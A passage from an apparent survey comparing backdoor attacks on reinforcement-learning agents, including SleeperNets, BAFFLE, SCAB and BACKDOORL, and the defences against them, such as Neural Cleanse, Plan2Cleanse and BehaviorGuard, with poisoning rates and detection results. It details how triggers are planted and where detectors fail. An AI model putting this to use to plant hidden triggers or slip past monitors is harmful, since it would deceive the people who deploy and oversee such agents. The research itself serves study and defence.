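| SleeperNets | Preset action | Up to 0.5% of steps | None | The victim's recorded episodes | As large as the future reward it cancels | Tested only on recorded states |
| BAFFLE | Worst action | 10% of records | A return-minimising policy | The dataset alone | Set to the 75th percentile | 20 steps in a row |
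| Daze | Preset action | 0.3% to 1% of steps, plus random moves | None | A simulator that the attacker writes | None | One sign in the robot tests |
| SCAB | Preset sequence | 3% chance per normal step | Two policies, an action detector and a trigger network | A copy of the game | None, because the opponent loses on purpose | 5% to 30% of steps |
| InfrectroRL | Preset action | No training data altered | None | The finished model | None | Repeated during an episode |

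The poisoning rates are not directly comparable because they are percentages of different totals. Kiourti and colleagues' 0.025% is 20,000 altered steps out of 80 million, while 10% of BAFFLE's datasets is 200,000 records in Hopper, 100,000 in Half-Cheetah and Walker2D, and 10,000 in Carla-Lane. By that count, the Carla-Lane attack altered half as much data as the Atari attack by Kiourti and colleagues, although its percentage is 400 times higher.

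An offline algorithm can learn from the same altered record many times, whereas the online algorithm that Kiourti and colleagues attacked learns from each step only once. In online training, a forced action can also change which states the agent visits next. The risk of discovery differs too, because an offline dataset stays available for anyone to inspect. Gong and colleagues tested BAFFLE at poisoning rates from 10% to 40%, so 10% is not a proven minimum. Zhao and colleagues later achieved similar or greater damage with 5% in most of their tests.

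SCAB's 3% is instead the chance of starting a trigger at each normal step, and each trigger lasts four steps. On average, about 33 normal steps pass between triggers, so triggers take up roughly a tenth of the game, not counting the time the opponent spends losing on purpose. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes the attack as poisoning 3% of training experiences, which seems too low by this count.

The attacks require between zero and four extra networks, with SCAB requiring the most. Its attacker trains ten competing policies to find a good normal opponent, and trains another policy to lose against ten different players. A third network infers the victim's actions from 100,000 recorded examples, and a fourth learns when to use the trigger over 100,000 timesteps of play. The attacker needs these networks because it cannot see the victim's actions or directly change the victim's rewards.

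BadRL's low poisoning rate also depends on the attacker's earlier practice in a simulator, which Cui and colleagues assume can last as long as necessary. For a self-driving car, they suggest that the attacker could collect data with its own vehicle in similar areas. The poisoning rate counts only the altered steps, so it doesn't include this preparation.

Few of the papers say how long an attack takes to run. Kiourti and colleagues' attack added almost no time to an ordinary Atari run of about 2.4 hours. For DGBA, Huang and colleagues report six to eight hours of clean training on one Nvidia RTX 4090 and another four to five hours for the attack, an increase of 50% to 80%. Vyas and colleagues say that InfrectroRL takes minutes instead of hours or days, which is plausible because it skips training, but they give no measurements. The tasks and hardware differ too much to rank the attacks by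 computing time.

### Does forcing the worst action cost more?

An attacker who wants to force the worst action needs some estimate of harm in every state, unlike one who presets an action. TrojDRL and InfrectroRL work without any extra network, while BAFFLE needs a return-minimising policy.

But BAFFLE's attacker can train that policy from the published dataset, with no simulator and no access to the victim's training. Ashcraft and Karra didn't need a second network, because the victim learned to do badly from reversed rewards. They did need control of the training environment, as did Kiourti and colleagues to make their victim take a preset action.

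Several preset-action attacks need as much preparation as BAFFLE or more. Q-Incept's attacker trains a network to estimate action values, and BadRL's attacker needs a simulator as well. SCAB needs a policy designed to lose, much like the one in BACKDOORL, except that the attacker's own agent follows it. Attackers use these extra networks mostly to make up for limited access, a tight limit on false rewards or a small number of altered steps, so the need to estimate harm is only one of several reasons for the extra preparation.

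Forcing the worst action may require more altered data. A preset action is the same in every state, so the network only has to recognise the trigger, whereas forcing the worst action requires it to learn a second policy as well as the normal one. Reported poisoning rates were 5% to 40% for worst-action attacks and 1% or below for most preset-action attacks. This gap is only suggestive, because DGBA, SCAB and some Q-Incept tests are exceptions and the offline rates are measured differently.

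An experiment in *Fox in the Henhouse* also suggests that more complex responses are harder to learn. It tested three-step responses in Pong with the same algorithm and the same 3% setting. The success rate was 62.0% to 67.3% when the victim had to repeat one action three times, but 22.2% to 24.1% when the sequence mixed different actions, such as down, up, down. These mixed sequences were still fixed in advance, so a worst action that depends on the state could be even harder to learn.

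In the Boxing comparison, BACKDOORL's imitation method taught the agent to do nothing with a poisoning rate of 3%, whereas in the original ant games, a rate of 10% was barely enough to teach the agent to lose. This is another hint, but the games and the measures of success differ, and the original agent had to keep losing long after the trigger had gone. None of these papers includes a fair test, which would keep the task, the access and the number of altered steps the same and change only what the trigger makes the agent do.

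## Does the choice of strategy change how a backdoor can be detected or removed?

A defender checking a trained agent needs a sign that distinguishes a backdoored agent from a normal one. Neural Cleanse, a defence from image classification, searches for a small change to the input that forces one particular output. PolicyCleanse, which Guo and colleagues designed for two-player games in 2023, looks for a fall in the agent's return. Activation clustering looks for unusual activity inside the network. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) monitors the probabilities of the agent's actions. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) combines a search for falls in return with a test that hides parts of the image.

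The table shows which kinds of misbehaviour should produce each sign, and which ones each defence has faced in the tests described below.

| Sign | Preset action | Random action | Worst action | Defences and the attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small input change forces the same action everywhere | Yes | No | Only if the same action is always the worst | Neural Cleanse (preset, random, worst) |
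| The return falls | Only where the action does harm | Usually, if the trigger lasts | Yes | PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse (worst), BIRD and SHINE (preset, worst) |
| Hiding the trigger changes the action | Yes, unless the agent would have taken it anyway | Often | Yes | Plan2Cleanse in Atari games (preset) |
| Action probabilities depart from normal | Yes | Yes, but less steadily | Yes | BehaviorGuard (preset, random, worst) |
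| Activity inside the network is unusual | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Activation clustering (preset, worst) |

### An input change that forces one action

For each possible action $a$, Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that makes the network choose $a$ whatever else is in the image. If $\lambda$ marks the pixels that the patch covers, $\Delta$ gives their shades, and $\tilde{s}$ is the image with the patch, the search is

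$$\min_{\lambda, \Delta} \; \sum_s \ell\left(a, \pi(\tilde{s})\right) + w \sum_{i,j} \lambda_{ij}$$

The loss $\ell$ is large when the network doesn't choose $a$, and the second term, weighted by $w$, penalises large patches. If a very small patch can force one of the actions, the agent probably has a backdoor.

Kiourti and colleagues ran this search on their Breakout agents. For the preset-action backdoor, it produced a patch close to the real trigger, and they judged that a defender would recognise the attack from the patch. For the random-action backdoor, it produced a different patch for each of the four actions and missed the real trigger. They had expected this because the real trigger spreads the agent's choices over all the actions instead of forcing one.

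A worst action that varies from state to state should cause the same difficulty. Gong and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on nine agents for each of their four tasks. It identified none of the backdoored agents in Hopper or Half-Cheetah, and one each in Walker2D and Carla-Lane. They attribute the failures to the trigger not producing a single outcome. However, these agents also choose continuous quantities such as joint forces, and Kiourti and colleagues had warned that all the defences known in 2019 relied on the agent choosing among discrete actions. The low detection rate could therefore be due to the type of action as much as the strategy.

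Finding a trigger also doesn't guarantee that it can be removed. *BehaviorGuard* tests Neural Cleanse as a defence against the preset-action attack. After treatment, the agent's Breakout score fell from 33 to 23 with the trigger and from 445 to 252 without it. Chen, Chin and colleagues saw similar damage in their Breakout test, where the score without the trigger fell from 22.9 to 8.2. Their scores are lower throughout because they stopped each game after 550 steps.

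### A fall in return

PolicyCleanse trains an opponent to find moves that make the agent's return collapse, and then fine-tunes the agent so that those moves no longer work. The search can detect any action that is harmful enough. An attack that forces the worst action should therefore cause a clear drop in return, but one that forces a preset action may not. For instance, steering right beside the empty motorway exit barely lowers the car's return, so the search could miss that backdoor.

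Plan2Cleanse looks for the same sign without training an opponent. The defender needs a simulator and must be able to run the agent, but does not need to see its parameters. The search tries sequences of opponent's moves, $a_1, \dots, a_T$, and looks for the one that maximises the agent's reward with the sign reversed:

$$\max_{a_1, \dots, a_T} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} (-r_t)\right]$$

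The search builds a tree of possible moves, trying some at random and others close to the most damaging move found so far. The defender then replays the most damaging sequences to check that they reliably cause a failure.

Chen, Chin and colleagues tested the search on agents backdoored with the method from *BACKDOORL*. They used two versions of Run to Goal and a simulated mobile network, in which the agent assigns phones to base stations and one malicious phone can activate the trigger. They sorted the mobile-network agents by how often the trigger worked. Each figure is the share of search runs that found at least one working trigger within 1,000 episodes.

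| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

In the ant game, random moves did as well as PolicyCleanse, so the result there is weak evidence that a trained opponent helps. Chen, Chin and colleagues suggest that the ants have a narrow range of movement, which makes it easier to find a trigger by accident.

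A clever opponent can also beat an agent that has no backdoor, so a loss does not prove that one exists. The researchers ran the full search on clean agents and found no triggers. In the humanoid game, the discovered sequences were an average distance of 2.5 from the real trigger, compared with 3.7 for sequences from a clean model, so they were closer to the trigger but not copies of it.

After deployment, Plan2Cleanse steps in only when the opponent makes a move near a known trigger. It simulates several variations of the agent's next action and picks the one with the highest predicted return. In the humanoid game, the backdoored agent won 34.7% of triggered games without a defence, 39.7% with PolicyCleanse and 53.3% with Plan2Cleanse. A clean agent won 47.0%. Since the agent defended by Plan2Cleanse won more often than the clean one, part of the gain probably came from planning ahead, which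 would help any agent. In the ant game, the agent won more often with PolicyCleanse (40.3%) than with Plan2Cleanse (31.3%). Each corrected action in these two games takes about 2,000 simulated steps, which may be too slow for a real robot. The much simpler corrections in the mobile network took 26 milliseconds on average.

Chen, Chin and colleagues point out that a defender can replace the return with any other measure of failure, and they looked for falls in their humanoid tests. In the motorway example, a defender could search for anything that makes the car leave its route. This would extend the method to preset actions that reduce the agent's reward only slightly, but only if the defender thinks of the right failure beforehand.

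BIRD and SHINE also start from poor performance, but they try to recover the trigger and then change the agent's network. BIRD reconstructs a likely trigger and fine-tunes the network to weaken the neurons that respond to it. SHINE examines the agent's behaviour in an environment where the trigger appears, locates the part of the observation responsible for the failures, and retrains the agent to ignore it. According to the comparison by Chen, Chin and colleagues, both methods need access to the network's parameters, but only BIRD needs clean data. SHINE can only learn from failures that have already happened.

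### Looking at or repairing the observation

For Atari games, Plan2Cleanse looks for signs of a backdoor without using the return. It divides the screen into 49 cells and hides them one at a time, filling each with colours from its surroundings. If hiding exactly one of the cells changes the agent's action, Plan2Cleanse counts the frame as a vote for that cell. Otherwise, it discards the frame.

The test used agents with SleeperNets' preset-action backdoor. With four differently shaped triggers, 70% to 94% of the votes went to the correct part of the screen. A clean agent shown the same kind of trigger produced a vote in only 18 of 1,000 frames. Even a harmless preset action would produce such votes if it differs from what the agent would otherwise have done. The test should in principle also work for worst actions, but Chen, Chin and colleagues report no experiment with them.

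After locating the trigger, Plan2Cleanse uses planning again to choose a replacement action. In Pong, this raised the average score with the trigger present from 0.03 to 0.95. The maximum was 1 because each game stopped after one point. In Breakout, it raised the score from 16.3 to 20.5, compared with 22.9 in normal play. The defense was less effective against larger patches. In Pong, the defended agent scored 0.99 with a 3×3 patch but 0.75 with a 5×5 one.

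Another approach is to clean every observation before the agent sees it. In 2022, Bharti and colleagues proposed a defence that learns from clean play how observations normally vary, then projects each new observation onto those normal patterns. The projection is meant to remove anything foreign, such as a patch. It does not depend on which action the trigger would have made the agent take.

The evidence on this projection is mixed. In the Breakout test by Chen, Chin and colleagues, it was the best of the defences, scoring 21.5 with the trigger present. In *BehaviorGuard*, it cut the Breakout score without a trigger from 445 to 212. The short games in *Plan2Cleanse* may have hidden some of this damage, because small errors have less time to add up. The clean scores in *Plan2Cleanse* are also questionable, since the figures for this defence and for BIRD are identical with and without the trigger,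 even in their standard deviations.

State recovery goes further and replaces the observation with a prediction. The defender trains a network $f$ to model how the environment responds to actions, and uses the last trusted state to estimate the next one:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Whether state recovery works depends more on the type of trigger than on the type of action the backdoor forces. If a sticker changes only what the camera records, the predicted state leaves the sticker out, and the agent can act normally on the prediction. The method fails if the trigger is part of the real state, as the opponent's moves are in *BACKDOORL*. It also needs an accurate model, because an error in one prediction carries over into the next.

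### A shift in the action probabilities

BehaviorGuard compares the agent's action probabilities with a record of its normal behaviour. At each timestep $t$, it calculates a drift score:

$$\text{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k} \left( \frac{p_{t,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k} \right)^2$$

Here $p_{t,k}$ is the current probability of action $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

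Suppose a car can only keep to its lane or brake, with average probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for each. If the probabilities at one step are 0.7 and 0.3, both are one standard deviation from the mean, and the score is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. If a trigger makes the car certain to brake, both are eight standard deviations away, and the score is (64 + 64) / 2 = 64. The score doesn't include the reward, so braking would stand out even on an empty road where it did no harm.

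The method judges a whole run by combining the average drift score with the share of timesteps whose scores are rare. It raises an alarm if the result is higher than in 95% of clean runs, so about one clean run in 20 would also raise it. A separate rule protects the agent during a run. If the drift stays high for five steps in a row, the defence starts replacing the agent's action half the time with the action that was most common at that point in clean runs.

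*BehaviorGuard* is unusual in testing several defences against both strategies. The Atari agents had Kiourti and colleagues' strong preset-action backdoor, and the agents in the two-player games had the *BACKDOORL* backdoor. The figures are average scores for the Atari games and percentages of games won for the two-player games. The trigger was present in every column except the last, which shows the backdoored agent's normal play.

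| Game | Strategy | No defence | Ordinary retraining | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Preset action | 33 | 309 | 404 | 571 | 518 | 445 |
| Space Invaders | Preset action | 114 | 752 | 653 | 952 | 783 | 722 |
| Seaquest | Preset action | 141 | – | 1,631 | – | 1,656 | 1,663 |
| Pong | Preset action | 2.1 | 3.0 | – | 17.9 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| You Shall Not Pass | Worst action | 18.3% | 27.7% | 43.6% | 47.2% | 47.8% | 48.7% |
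| Sumo | Worst action | 15.9% | 27.8% | 29.3% | 35.8% | 36.6% | 33.0% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | Worst action | 18.8% | 37.4% | 42.4% | 45.2% | 49.7% | 49.9% |

BIRD, SHINE and BehaviorGuard restored most of the lost performance under both strategies. The researchers write that SHINE struggles with the triggers in two-player games, but agents defended with it won only 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points less often than those defended with BehaviorGuard. A larger doubt about SHINE is that Chen, Chin and colleagues could not match its published performance, even though they used its official code for Atari games and exchanged emails with its first author.

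BehaviorGuard also faced the random-action attack. The researchers conclude that the defence is more stable against preset actions, because these push the probabilities steadily in one direction. Their scores show little difference:

| Game | Preset action, no defence | Preset action, defended | Random action, no defence | Random action, defended | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 33 | 518 | 213 | 495 | 445 |
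| Space Invaders | 114 | 783 | 357 | 760 | 722 |
| Seaquest | 141 | 1,656 | 717 | 1,669 | 1,663 |
| Pong | 2.1 | 18.2 | 8.1 | 20.0 | 16.9 |

The random-action agents had lost less performance before the defence was applied, so the defence had less to recover, but they ended up performing about as well as the others.

Oddly, the defended agents often scored more than they did in normal play. The substitute action depends only on how much time has passed, not on where the ball or the enemy is. It is useful if every game unfolds in nearly the same way, which may be true of these Atari games but would not be true of traffic. The researchers acknowledge that the defence may need a new record of normal behaviour when conditions change, such as when the agent meets new opponents. They plan to leave tests against attackers who know about the defence for later work.

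Detecting the worst-action attack required an extra measurement. In the three two-player games, the drift score and the share of rare scores together detected 45% to 52% of triggered episodes at a false alarm rate of 1%. Adding a measure of how quickly the pattern of drift changes raised detection to between 88% and 92%. Backdoored agents had more widely spread drift scores than clean ones in Breakout, but more tightly bunched scores in Sumo. The researchers attribute this difference to the opponent in Sumo, whose behaviour makes even a clean agent's choices vary. The attack strategy may also contribute, but the experiments change it at the same time as they add an opponent.

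It is also unclear how the method works in these games. The drift formula requires a probability for each action on a fixed list, but the robots choose continuous joint movements. *BehaviorGuard* describes the two-player games as a test with continuous actions, yet its conclusion lists extending the method to such actions as future work.

Differences between attacks within one strategy can matter as much as the choice of strategy. In a further test, the attacker kept the false training rewards within a natural range, as Q-Incept does. BIRD then recovered 64% of the lost performance, SHINE 72% and BehaviorGuard 109%. Against the ordinary attacks, BIRD had recovered 88% and SHINE 107%. The researchers attribute the lower recovery with BIRD and SHINE to the lack of unusual rewards for them to find. This explanation is doubtful, because Q-Incept restricts the rewards in the training data, not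 the rewards that the agent earns after deployment.

BehaviorGuard also takes less time than BIRD or SHINE. Building its record of normal behaviour took 19 minutes, and playing 1,000 episodes took 16 minutes with the defence and 14 without it. The reported stages add up to about 1.6 hours for BIRD and 7 hours for SHINE, most of it spent finding triggers and retraining.

### Activity inside the network

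A trigger has to affect the network's internal activity to affect the action, so a defender might be able to detect the trigger there under either strategy. Activation clustering records the activity of the last layer for many observations and sorts the results into two groups. If one group is much smaller than the other, it may contain the triggered observations.

Kiourti and colleagues tried to detect a backdoor that forces a preset action in Breakout by clustering observations according to the network activity they produce. This failed even when 10% of the sample contained the trigger, because those observations were grouped with clean ones. They also considered spectral signatures, which look for statistical outliers in the same activity, but judged the method unsuitable without running it. Both methods require the training data, which a victim who downloads a finished agent does not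 have.

Gong and colleagues tried both methods on their worst-action backdoors. In the robot tasks, an average of between 5% and 19% of the flagged observations contained the trigger. Flagging at random would have done about as well if the sample had the same 10% share of triggered observations as the poisoned dataset. The methods did better in Carla-Lane, but the results varied greatly with the learning algorithm. Activation clustering found every triggered observation without a false alarm for the agent trained with CQL, but found none for the agents trained with BCQ and BEAR.

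*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* proposes monitoring the network's activations while the agent runs. A detector learns the normal pattern of activations from clean observations and flags departures from it. The method is meant for triggers that blend into the environment, which an inspection of the image alone might miss. It requires access to the network, and it can detect a trigger but does not repair the agent.

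### Fine-tuning on clean data

The simplest way to remove a backdoor is to keep training the agent on clean data in the hope that it forgets the trigger. Gong and colleagues tried this with records the agents had never seen, the originals that the poisoned records had replaced. They trained for a tenth as long as in the original run, then showed the trigger on every 20th step. Average performance with the trigger improved by 3.4% in Hopper, 8.1% in Half-Cheetah and 1.2% in Carla-Lane, but worsened by 0.9% in Walker2D.

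The trigger had reduced performance in Half-Cheetah by only 23.4%, so the small improvement from fine-tuning recovered roughly a quarter to a third of the loss. Most of the backdoor's effect remained in every task. *BACKDOORL* reports a similar outcome in two-player games, where fine-tuning weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

Both of these attacks forced the worst action, so they don't show whether a preset action is easier to forget. *BehaviorGuard* tested ordinary retraining against both strategies. Against preset actions, retraining recovered 67% of the lost score in Breakout and all of it in Space Invaders, but only 6% in Pong, where it also cut the score without a trigger from 16.9 to 7.1. Against worst actions, it recovered 31% of the lost wins in You Shall Not Pass, 60% in Run to Goal and 70% in Sumo. The results for preset actions vary so widely that the task seems to matter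 more than the strategy.
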